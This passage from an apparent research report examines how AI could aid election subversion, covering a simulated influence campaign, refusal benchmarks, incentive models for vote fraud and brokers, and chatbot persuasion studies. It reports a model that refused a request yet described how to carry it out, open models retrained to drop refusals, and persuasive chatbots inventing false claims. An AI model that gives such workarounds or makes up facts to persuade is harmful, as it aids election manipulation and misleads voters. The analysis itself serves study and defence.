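The September scores also predate a successor model, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists influence campaigns among the subjects in the new model's system card. The successor is generally stronger, so Mythos 5.1's scores are best read as a minimum for what the leading models can do without safeguards.

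### A campaign against simulated citizens

Unlike Anthropic's tests, the IO Factory simulation estimates how far a campaign shifts its audience. Olejnik and colleagues ran two designs, each with 13 matched pairs of runs and 10,000 simulated citizens per run. One run in each pair also had 1,000 AI operators and an AI manager that gave them private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, including reconnaissance, narrative design, content production, amplification and evaluation.

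Agents did all of this work, running on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. This is some evidence that an operation doesn't need the best commercial model to fill its roles. It's weaker evidence that the agents could organise themselves, because a separate program controlled which actions each phase allowed and could force the campaign into the next phase when time ran out.

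The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the average change in the citizens' attitudes in a run without a campaign from the change in the matching run with one. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects rose 0.132 points more with the campaign, and trust in Russia rose 0.130 points more. In the second design, trust in public institutions fell 0.336 points more. Each figure comes from 13 pairs of runs, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

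The size of these shifts depends on the rule that the researchers chose for how a post changes a citizen's mind. Each time a citizen sees a relevant post, the simulation moves the citizen's attitude by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ,

where p is how persuasive the post is, τ is the citizen's trust in the source, u is a weight for that citizen, and r adjusts for having seen the post before. λ is the rate at which the attitude can change, d is the direction in which the post pushes, and γ is the confidence of the reading. A language model acting as judge supplies p, d and γ. The researchers set λ before the run.

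For example, with a persuasiveness of 0.5, a trust of 0.6, a confidence of 0.8, a λ of 0.1 and the other terms equal to 1, the post moves the citizen by 0.024 points. If the researchers had chosen a λ of 0.2, it would have moved the citizen by 0.048 points. They have no observations of real people to show which value is right, so equally defensible assumptions could have produced a shift much larger or smaller than 0.336.

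The campaign was also unrealistically large, with one operator for every ten citizens. At that ratio, an electorate of ten million would have a million operators. About half of the citizens had some recorded interaction involving an operator. Even so, the largest shift was only 3.4 percent of the scale.

IO Factory is more useful for finding the stage at which a campaign stalls. It records separately whether a post exists, whether a citizen sees it and whether the citizen's attitude changes. In the first design, the runs processed about 495,000 exposures for each attitude, and roughly a third or fewer of them changed the attitude.

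### Who was short of labour?

Whether a language model's help with office work changes an election depends on who gets the help. Ruling parties and local political machines gain little, because a ruling party's ministries can already do this work and most of a political machine's work is visiting people.

Foreign states already have professional staff, but may lack enough people who write well in the language of each target country. For them, the gain in breadth that Wack and co-authors found probably matters more than the gain in volume, because it lets the same staff cover more subjects and, with translation, more countries. A state that had concentrated on three foreign elections might now target ten, though this doesn't by itself make any of the attempts more likely to succeed.

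For a firm that sells influence, labour is a large part of the cost of each job. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is office work. A model that makes that work ten times as fast brings the cost down to $28,000, ignoring the price of the model. The firm can keep the difference as profit or cut its price, and a lower price would bring in clients who couldn't afford the service before, such as candidates for local office. The addition of these clients seems more important than any improvement in what the firm produces. Local races also have fewer voters, so a small effect is more likely to decide them.

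Lone individuals gain the most. A single operator in rural Bangladesh, one of the cases in Anthropic's report, used an automated system to generate at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 longer stories. Before language models, one person could not have kept up that output for long, so labour would have limited how much the operator could publish. But labour probably wasn't what limited the operator's effect on votes, since Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond the accounts that posted it.

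Opposition movements in exile fall between the firm and the individual. They tend to have committed supporters and some media outlets but little money for staff, so a model could let them run a much larger operation than they could otherwise afford.

### What refusals achieve

If models save labour, their developers can try to deny that help to people who would misuse it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 requests, half of them harmful, such as for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as for campaign material. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. The rates were lower, at 94 percent for Opus 4.7 and 90 percent for Sonnet 4.6, in longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operations.

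By September little had changed. Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67 percent of the harmful single requests and none of the legitimate ones, and it responded appropriately 90 percent of the time in a new set of longer election conversations. Anthropic reports similar figures for its other recent models, with differences mostly within the margin of error. In one of the conversations, the model repeatedly refused to build a list of supporters with invented identities but described how someone could build one.

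The single-request scores are clearly better than in 2024. The models that refused malicious requests in the DisElect study also refused innocent questions about elections, whereas Mythos 5.1 distinguished between the two almost perfectly. The longer conversations better reflect how a determined operator behaves. An operator can hold many conversations, so a failure rate of one in ten helps them more than it might seem, although each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the account.

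These scores seem hard to reconcile with the operations Anthropic caught, in which Claude did a great deal of work. The likely explanation is that the test requests plainly break the rules. In the autonomous-campaign tests, for example, the user asks outright for voter suppression. Much of the office work in a real operation looks innocent by itself. A job description or a table of constituencies reads the same whether the campaign is honest or not, and Anthropic found that a Kenyan operator had used an identical workflow for political posts and for shop advertisements. A model trained to refuse everything an influence operation might need would also refuse most of what an ordinary campaign office does.

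Monitoring can catch what refusals miss, because it covers an account's activity as a whole. A model developer may see an operation while its organisers are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees one only after it has begun to post. But a ban from one company's service doesn't prevent an operator from trying another's. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Sharing such tips helps as long as the operator keeps using services whose companies share them.

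Openly available models put a firmer limit on what one company can prevent. A developer can't monitor how a downloaded model is used or cut off the user's access, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing. So when Claude refuses, an operator loses only the advantage Claude has over the best model that will do the job.

That difference is now small for plain writing and translation. The DisElect results suggest that models were good enough for short political posts two years ago, and free models have improved a lot since. The difference probably still matters for running a campaign with little supervision. Iranian propaganda institutions went to some trouble to use Claude even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran, which suggests that they preferred it to any model they could run themselves. But if free models keep improving, they will eventually do as well as Mythos 5.1 did on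 a test like the September one. Refusals by the leading companies will then have delayed this kind of help without preventing it.

The delay matters less to a state or a firm like the one behind the Malaysian platform, which has programmers who can set up a free model and build tools around it. A lone operator with little technical skill depends more on a finished commercial product, so a refusal or a ban is a bigger setback. Refusals therefore most restrain the people who had the least office labour. These people are also the least likely to have an audience, a network of brokers or an official willing to help them.

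## Compliance: getting officials, brokers and voters to take part

A language model can draw up the schedule for a fraud, but officials, brokers and voters still have to take part. An official who signs a false tally risks prison. A broker can keep the money meant for voters, and a voter who accepts it can vote for someone else. Any of them may also report the fraud to a journalist or the police.

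### One operative's choice

Rundlett and Svolik, who argue in *Deliver the Vote!* that most fraud is the work of local operatives, built a model of when such a person takes part. *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors*, a later paper that re-examines their model, sets out the payoffs. An operative who adds votes for a candidate collects a reward if the candidate wins. If the candidate loses, the operative gets no reward and bears a cost, such as prosecution under the new government. Let w be the reward per added vote after a win, c the cost per added vote after a loss, and p the operative's estimate of the chance of winning. Cheating pays if

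pw > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (w + c).

For example, a polling official might be able to add 200 votes for the sitting mayor, whose party will pay $10 a vote if the mayor wins. If the mayor loses, the official expects fines and lost earnings worth $30 a vote. An official who gives the mayor a 90 percent chance of winning can expect to gain 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $6,000 = $1,200 from cheating. At a 60 percent chance, the official can expect to lose $1,200 and so stays honest. The break-even chance is 30 ÷ (10 + 30), or 75 percent, even if the official can add only 20 votes.

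The party could lower the break-even point to 50 percent by paying $30 a vote. But rewards that depend on winning and promises of protection are worth little to someone who expects the party to lose. Harvey's *The Machinery of Manipulation* also stresses how much manipulation depends on a ruling party's ability to reward its agents and shield them from personal risk.

### Why operatives cheat together

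An operative's estimate of p depends partly on what they expect other operatives to do. Each one sees how popular the candidate is in their own precinct and uses this to judge the candidate's popularity elsewhere. An operative who sees strong support infers that colleagues see it too, expect a win and will cheat, which makes a win even more likely. Operatives who see weak support infer the opposite, and they abandon the candidate together.

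Rundlett and Svolik published a correction in 2024 with a worked example. In the corrected example, each cheating operative adds 20 percentage points to the candidate's share in one precinct, and local support lies within 10 points of national support. The cost per vote after a loss is 1 unit. The candidate values office enough to offer a reward of 3.62 units, so operatives cheat even if they see only about a 22 percent chance of winning. Applying the model's formulas to several levels of genuine support gives these results:

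| Genuine support | Operatives who cheat | Points added by fraud | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | 0 | 15% |
| 25% | 32% | 6 | 31% |
| 33% | 72% | 14 | 47% |
| 36% | 87% | 17 | 53% |
| 45% | All | 20 | 65% |
| 60% | All | 20 | 80% |

A candidate with 33 percent support would have won if every operative had cheated, but more than a quarter of them did not. A candidate with 60 percent support got 20 points of fraud without needing any. Neither got the amount of fraud they would have wanted, because no single operative decides the total.

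The numbers are illustrative, and few real frauds could add 20 points everywhere. The correction changed the formula for the reward but not the main conclusions. It did reverse one secondary result, so that when holding office is very valuable, greater variation in support between precincts now reduces fraud instead of increasing it.

The model predicts more fraud in precincts where the incumbent is genuinely popular. Rundlett and Svolik found preliminary support for this in anomalies in Russian precinct results from 2011 and 2012. The pattern could also arise because places with many loyal voters have many loyal officials, who would cheat whatever they expected their colleagues to do.

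The formula has no term for the quality of the plan or the effort of writing it. To recruit more operatives, an AI system would have to raise the reward, reduce the expected punishment or convince them that the candidate will win. Fake polls might convince them, but operatives can compare a poll with the mood in their own precinct.

Election rules can also make operatives less confident that the incumbent will win. *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors* considers a country divided into many similar districts. If the incumbent must win half of them, an operative who is undecided about cheating puts the chance of victory at 50 percent. If the incumbent must win 80 percent of them, the operative's estimate falls to 20 percent, so the same effort requires a reward two and a half times as large. An incumbent with a real majority would still win, because similar districts tend to vote alike.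 Actual districts differ far more, and the paper presents the result only as a proof of concept.

Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue in *Electoral College and Election Fraud* that the American electoral college discourages fraud. In a national popular vote, parties would want to manipulate votes where they control the local government and courts. The electoral college makes votes in swing states more valuable, and fraud is harder and riskier there because political control is divided. Trump had roughly this problem in 2020, when his most dependable officials were in states he had already won.

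### Voters who take the money

A secret ballot lets a voter accept a payment and still vote as they like. If the deal is a one-off, the voter has no reason to keep it, and a party that expects this has no reason to pay. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) explains how such deals can survive. Brokers and voters are often neighbours who deal with each other election after election, so a broker can stop helping anyone who seems to have voted against the party.

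Suppose a voter would give up $5 to vote for the party she prefers, and a broker gives her gifts worth $20 each. If nobody can find out how she voted, she keeps the gift and votes as she likes. If there is a one-in-three chance that the broker finds out and withholds the next gift, disobeying costs her $6.67 on average, which is more than $5, so she complies. If the chance is one in five, disobeying costs her $4, so she votes for her own party. The broker can therefore get her to comply without always finding out how she voted, as long as he is better informed than a stranger would be.

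Brokers in Argentina could get information about how people voted because parties printed their own ballots and gave them directly to voters, and because brokers knew many voters personally. One organiser told Stokes that a neighbour who had voted against the party couldn't look you in the eye on election day. Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes concluded from surveys in 2002 that vote buying worked among low-income Argentines when parties could monitor what voters did.

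In 2003 Stokes and her colleagues asked 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces whether party operatives could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted. Although the ballot was officially secret, 37 percent said yes and 51 percent said no. Brokers were more confident. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) reports that over 80 percent of surveyed brokers thought they would realise if a neighbour they often dealt with voted for a candidate they opposed. The brokers attributed this mostly to daily contact with their neighbours. The researchers couldn't check the brokers' guesses against real ballots, and brokers have reason to exaggerate a skill that parties pay for.

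A party can get around the secret ballot by paying known supporters to turn out, since it can see who comes to the polling station. Someone still has to know who supports the party and wouldn't otherwise vote.

### Brokers who keep it

Parties hire brokers because brokers know the voters better, which also makes it hard for parties to check their work. When Stokes and colleagues asked brokers how many of their peers keep benefits intended for voters, over 90 percent of those who answered said that at least some did. Nearly a quarter of the sample said that half did.

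Brokers can also spend the money honestly but in ways that do little for the party. When asked whether a hypothetical broker would favour loyal supporters or undecided voters, both certain to turn out, about 70 percent of respondents chose the loyal supporters. Gifts to these supporters change few votes, but they build up the broker's personal following, which he can use to fill a rally or bargain with the party.

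Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín (2015), in *Parties, Brokers and Voter Mobilization*, model how a party deals with brokers who may not do the work. The party agrees to pay a broker for a certain amount of effort and withholds the money if it catches him doing less. If the work costs the broker C in time and trouble, and the party detects shirking with probability q, the lowest payment that makes the work worthwhile is

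payment = C ÷ q.

If the work costs a broker $100 and the party would catch him shirking half the time, it has to pay him $200. If it would catch him only a quarter of the time, it has to pay $400. Better monitoring lowers the amount the party must pay each broker, so it can afford to buy more turnout.

Mexican parties sometimes ask brokers for lists of the voters they promise to bring and compare these with who turned up. More often they judge a broker by the results at the local polling stations. A bad result at a single station could mean that the broker was lazy or that local people turned against the party. A second station makes it easier to tell which, because a lazy broker should do badly at both, while a chance swing may affect only one. If the chance swings at the two stations are unrelated, splitting the precinct's voters between them halves the variance of the combined result.

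Mexico adds a polling station for every 750 registered voters in a precinct, so precincts just above the threshold have one more station than almost identical precincts just below it. Larreguy and colleagues found that an extra station raised turnout by about one percentage point and increased votes for the PAN and the PRI, two parties known for buying turnout, by around 2.5 percent. Votes for the third main party, the PRD, which had recently campaigned against vote buying, didn't rise. They should have if shorter queues were the reason for the higher turnout.

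Some researchers think this literature overstates how disloyal brokers are. *Why Do Clientelist Brokers Go Rogue?* (2022), a study of Mexico, argues that many brokers want a lasting relationship with a patron, which makes them less likely to cheat. *Political Brokers* (Larreguy, Montiel Olea and Querubín, 2017), a study of the Mexican teachers' union, suggests that a newly elected party may find it very hard to win over brokers with long-standing ties to a rival, even once it has government resources to offer them. Both arguments imply that even excellent planning wouldn't make it easy for an outsider to buy an existing network.

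Building a new broker network takes many people. In the 2010 Venezuelan legislative campaign, the opposition divided Petare, a poor area of Caracas, into 38 zones, each with a chief and six assistants, for a total of 266 people. Some chiefs had explicit quotas for how many voters to turn out, and they controlled local jobs, such as street sweeping, which they could give to followers.

### A warning to Afghan officials

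Officials have less reason to falsify a count if they expect someone to check it. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) tested this during Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010. Each province elected several members, many by small margins, so adding even a few votes at each polling station could be worthwhile.

Managers at 6,038 polling centres recorded the results on forms. They posted one copy outside for the public and sent others to one of 34 provincial centres, which combined the totals. Changing the forms at a provincial centre was enough to change the result.

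Callen and Long chose 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals. On election day, their staff gave a letter to the managers of 238 centres. It said that researchers would photograph the posted forms the next day and compare them with the official results. The other 233 managers got no letter. Staff returned to all 471 centres the next day to take the photographs.

Many results changed on the way to the capital. Where the researchers could compare the form at the polling station with the official version, only 21 percent of the forms showed the same votes for every candidate. The most common pattern was to add votes for some candidates and remove a smaller number from others. In one case, the polling station's form listed votes for several candidates, while the official version listed none and gave a different manager's name.

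The letters reduced several signs of fraud. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 8.1 percent of the centres that got a letter and 18.9 percent of the others. Votes for the best-connected candidate in each province fell from about 21 per polling station to about 15, while the average across all candidates didn't change.

The most direct measure, the number of votes changed after the forms left the polling station, is less certain. Many forms were never posted or disappeared before the photographers came, so the team obtained photographs of only 20 percent of the forms at centres that received letters and 15 percent at the others. Callen and Long estimated that the letters reduced changes to the votes of candidates with ties to the provincial centre by 9 to 17 votes per polling station, depending on which forms were missing. The confidence interval around this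 range includes zero. The votes for the best-connected candidates are better evidence, because official results were available for 461 of the 471 centres.

The study covered only places safe enough for its staff to visit, and fraud may have worked differently in rural areas. Callen and Long knew of no candidate who had received a criminal penalty for fraud. Officials still had some reason to worry about exposure, because a complaints commission threw out about a quarter of the ballots in that election, and 30 seats changed hands.

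The experiment suggests that inexpensive technology can make officials less willing to cheat, and language models could make this kind of check cheaper. The researchers copied 48,871 vote entries by hand from their photographs. A model that can read images couldn't recover forms that someone had torn down, but it could probably do most of the copying much faster, which would let a small group of volunteers check a whole country.

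### Suspicious numbers and people who talk

Election forensics means searching published results for patterns that suggest fraud because honest voting rarely produces them. Examples include far too many polling stations reporting exactly 75 percent for one candidate, or a group of stations where turnout and the winner's share are both close to 100 percent. If two elections take place on the same day, investigators can also compare turnout in each. If one station reports 600 votes for president and only 450 for parliament, the gap may have an innocent explanation, but hundreds of such gaps that grow with the winner's share are harder to explain.

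These tests can miss a lot. Callen and Long cite research that found signs of fraud in about 20 percent of Afghanistan's 398 districts using fairly insensitive tests, but their own photographs showed changes to 79 percent of the forms they could compare. The two figures cover different places and units, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also point out that a competent manipulator can produce numbers that look normal. Those numbers would still conflict with a signed form or a box of paper ballots, so forensic tests are most useful for choosing which boxes to open.

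Participants can also expose a scheme. If each of n participants independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^n. That is about 90 percent with 10 participants, 37 percent with 100, and below 1 percent with 500. These figures are only a rough guide, because real participants influence one another and fear of a ruler may keep them quiet for years.

By the same calculation, AI helps far more with hiding an influence operation than with hiding ballot fraud. Suppose an influence operation has 100 participants, of whom 90 do office work. If a model replaces those 90, the chance of secrecy rises from 37 to 90 percent. In a ballot fraud scheme of the same size, where 90 participants are polling officials and a model replaces the 10 organisers, the chance rises only to 40 percent.

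Exposing fraud can also reduce support for a ruler, even if the courts don't act. Reuter and Szakonyi repeated their Russian survey experiment on fraud in May 2018 and got the same result.

### Can AI make human cooperation unnecessary?

A would-be ruler has always needed soldiers, civil servants and other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. People who write about AI-enabled coups worry that AI could do these jobs, so that refusal would no longer be an obstacle to seizing power.

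Applied to elections, the argument starts from the premise that subversion usually needs many people, which the historical record supports. It also assumes that AI can do what those people do, that the organiser can put AI in their place, and that courts, legislators and the security forces will accept the result. Each of these three assumptions is plausible in some settings.

Automated counting is the clearest example of technology removing the need for cooperation. In Moscow in 2011, falsifying the vote took the cooperation of many polling-station commissions. If a central computer had counted electronic votes with no paper record, a few people with access to it could have done the same using ordinary software, without a language model. Paper ballots with an independent audit restore the need for cooperation.

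A government might also replace its election staff with AI. A model could do much of the work of clerks, who maintain voter lists, check postal ballots, answer complaints and prepare totals for certification. A clerk may refuse an illegal order or report it, but a system that takes instructions only from a minister may do neither. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, but a government could use a model without such training.

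This is the strongest form of the argument because it concerns the actors who have been best at stealing elections. It also depends on power that most would-be manipulators lack. Replacing thousands of clerks usually takes money, contracts and rule changes, so opponents would have time to object before the vote. A ruler who can overcome those objections probably has loyal officials already. Replacing clerks would matter most to a ruler who formally controls the administration but can't rely on its staff.

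Physical ballots are much harder to handle without people. Someone has to hand them out, watch the box, open it and move it to storage, usually in front of party representatives and neighbours. A model can't put a false ballot in a box. Collecting absentee ballots, as in North Carolina, also takes people.

Legal authority is a separate obstacle. A certificate of election is valid only if the person or board issuing it has the legal power to do so. Trump's would-be electors had no such power when they signed their certificates in 2020. A model could have written the same documents in seconds, but they would still have been invalid. A legislature could give an AI system the power to certify results, but a majority of its members would have to agree.

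### Recruiting, paying and watching people

AI may affect compliance more by making people easier to control than by replacing them. In the model by Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín, a party that doubles its chance of catching a lazy broker can halve his pay. A language model could help catch such brokers by comparing results at thousands of polling stations with past elections, reading brokers' reports and identifying brokers whose claims are inconsistent. Ruling parties and political machines would probably gain the most, because they already have networks to monitor.

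What parties can already do limits the gain from language models. Mexican parties were judging brokers by polling-station results long before language models existed, and in Venezuela software called Maisanta recorded the party preferences of individual voters. A model can analyse such data faster, but it can't reveal how someone voted in the booth or remove the chance swings that make one station's result ambiguous.

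The radio operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score employees' articles, a documented case of using a model to monitor participants, but the employees were paid media workers who had already agreed to the job. Judging an article is also much easier than finding out whether a broker gave away all 50 bags of food or sold half of them.

Recruiting officials by mass message looks much less promising. Suppose 2 percent of officials would agree to help and 5 percent would report the approach. Writing to 500 of them would produce 10 recruits and 25 reports to the authorities. A model makes it easy to write to 5,000, but reports would increase as fast as recruits. Organisers have usually approached people they know because they can guess who would refuse and who would report them.

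Shor's network in Moldova made payments through an existing banking app, so payment was not a serious obstacle. A language model could answer recipients' questions or keep the accounts, but the transfers would leave the same records for investigators.

Intimidation is a greater concern, because a threat can work even if the person making it is bluffing. When Stokes and her colleagues asked Argentines in 2003 how parties could discover their votes, 47 of them said that technology or computers were somehow involved. Voters today have more reason to believe that technology can reveal their votes, and a broker doesn't need an AI system to claim that one can reveal how everyone voted. Election officials can counter this by explaining how the ballot stays secret, but they have to convince the people who depend on the broker for food or work.

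## Persuasion: how far models change votes

Brokers have to monitor the voters they pay, which is unnecessary when voters have been persuaded. If language models could change enough minds, someone trying to subvert an election could do without brokers or complicit officials. How realistic this is depends on the size of the persuasion effect, which is the average change in attitude or vote intention among people who received a message, compared with people who did not.

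### What the experiments measure

Persuasion can change someone's attitude or stated vote intention without changing their vote. Suppose researchers ask people to rate how likely they are to vote for a candidate, from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will probably still vote for the other side, whereas someone who moves from 48 to 52 may switch. An average shift of four points can therefore change many votes or hardly any, depending on how many people started near the middle. People may also vote differently from how they told researchers they would, and researchers can't check because ballots are secret.

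Studies also report their results in different units. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives one result in three units. A chatbot openly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A single conversation moved those views by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The change was also reported as about half a point on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points in the share of people who took the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month. The last figure sounds the most dramatic partly because a person who moves only from neutral to mild support for the chatbot's side counts in full.

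### Persuasion before chatbots

Ordinary campaigning persuades very few people in American general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by real campaigns, and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments with a canvassing organisation, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, based on less evidence.

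Campaigns did persuade people in some circumstances. Contact many months before the election often worked at first, but the effect faded before people voted. Some campaigns also succeeded when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to those positions. Campaigns had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election, most voters follow their party and have already heard the arguments from the news.

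In each experiment, only a random group of voters got the extra message, while the opponent's campaign reached everyone alike. The zero effect therefore doesn't come from rival campaigns cancelling each other out.

Advertising experiments also find very small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 of them and concluded in 2020 that the effects were small whatever the message, sender or audience. In a comparison by Velez and colleagues, an ad moves a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) consider less than one percentage point a realistic estimate of how far political advertising shifts vote choice.

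The first experiments with language models used fixed texts. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported that propaganda articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, persuaded American readers almost as well as real foreign propaganda. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages from models shifted attitudes even on a ban on assault weapons. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and current ones can hold a conversation.

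### Conversations about candidates

Hause Lin and co-authors tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

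Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the larger shift as roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

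Fewer people changed how they planned to vote. David Rand, a senior author, put the share at about one in 25 in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About a third of the American effect on attitudes remained a month later.

The pattern fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little they didn't already know. Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit effect in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

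### What makes a model more persuasive

A companion study in *Science*, mentioned earlier, looked at policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 UK participants. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month.

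The team varied the models and their instructions to see what each change added.

| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
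| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from text. The gap was larger than the gain the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

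The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. An operator with some technical skill could therefore get much of this persuasive power without using a commercial service that might refuse their requests or ban them.

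The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

### Compared with campaign ads and human experts

Two studies from 2026 measured uplift by comparing models with what a campaign could use instead, namely ads and skilled people.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, conversations with four of the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. Conversations also increased opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video. The researchers based that estimate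 on an earlier experiment with a similar ad, adjusting for differences between the participants, because a technical fault left their own minimum-wage video blank.

People spent more time with the models than with the ads, so some of the models' advantage may come from length. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The researchers also measured attitudes only immediately afterwards.

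The video, an ordinary ad, moved opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, yet real campaigns have almost no effect on general elections. A model's 20-point effect in the same kind of survey could also shrink to very little in a real election. The comparison is loose, because the survey was about a policy and the field experiments were about candidates.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a harder test, since their human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, and the best performers in each group won up to £1,000. Humans and models argued by text with strangers about British policies. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points out of 100, the canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary online workers by 8.2. Forty-three of the debaters returned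 to practise for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, but still lost by 4.1 points.

In text, a model's uplift over a very good human persuader is about four or five points per conversation. The practical uplift for a campaign that relies on text is probably larger, because most campaigns can't hire persuaders that good and a model can talk to thousands of people at once. These results don't show how models compare with a canvasser at the door or a friend.

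The researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. Among those who responded, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Many claims, some of them false

Models seem to persuade largely by making many factual claims about what the other person has just said. For example, a voter who worries about hospital waiting times might get half a dozen figures about them within seconds. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to argue with facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

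The debater study tested this explanation by limiting a model to about 55 words per message instead of 294 and making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The model then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the restriction also changed the speed and length of the messages, the test can't show that the drop in claims alone was responsible. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding the model was.

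It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the settings that combined every advantage, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Rand suspects that a model asked to keep supplying more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

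False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. In the *Science* study, one model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims don't seem to make people suspicious either. In the debater study, how many of a persuader's claims were false had almost no relationship to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. An operator who doesn't care about the truth therefore loses little by letting a model make things up, at least when nobody else is there to correct it.

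Not every model fits this account. Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to argue with facts and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11. In their conversations, attitude change was strongly associated with urging people to take some action, but not clearly associated with citing sources and numbers. However, the chatbots may have urged action mainly when people were already being persuaded. The result from the slowed-down model is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed the change themselves, but the benefit of using more facts clearly varies between models.

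### Does it help to know the voter?

Many fears about AI and elections concern microtargeting, or tailoring a message to a particular person or group. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that microtargeting has worked in a variety of settings, and that models could remove its main limits, the labour of profiling people and writing to each one separately. Sceptics reply that tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message, and they doubt that responses vary much.

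The *Science* study largely supports the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. Personalising the messages this way added 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

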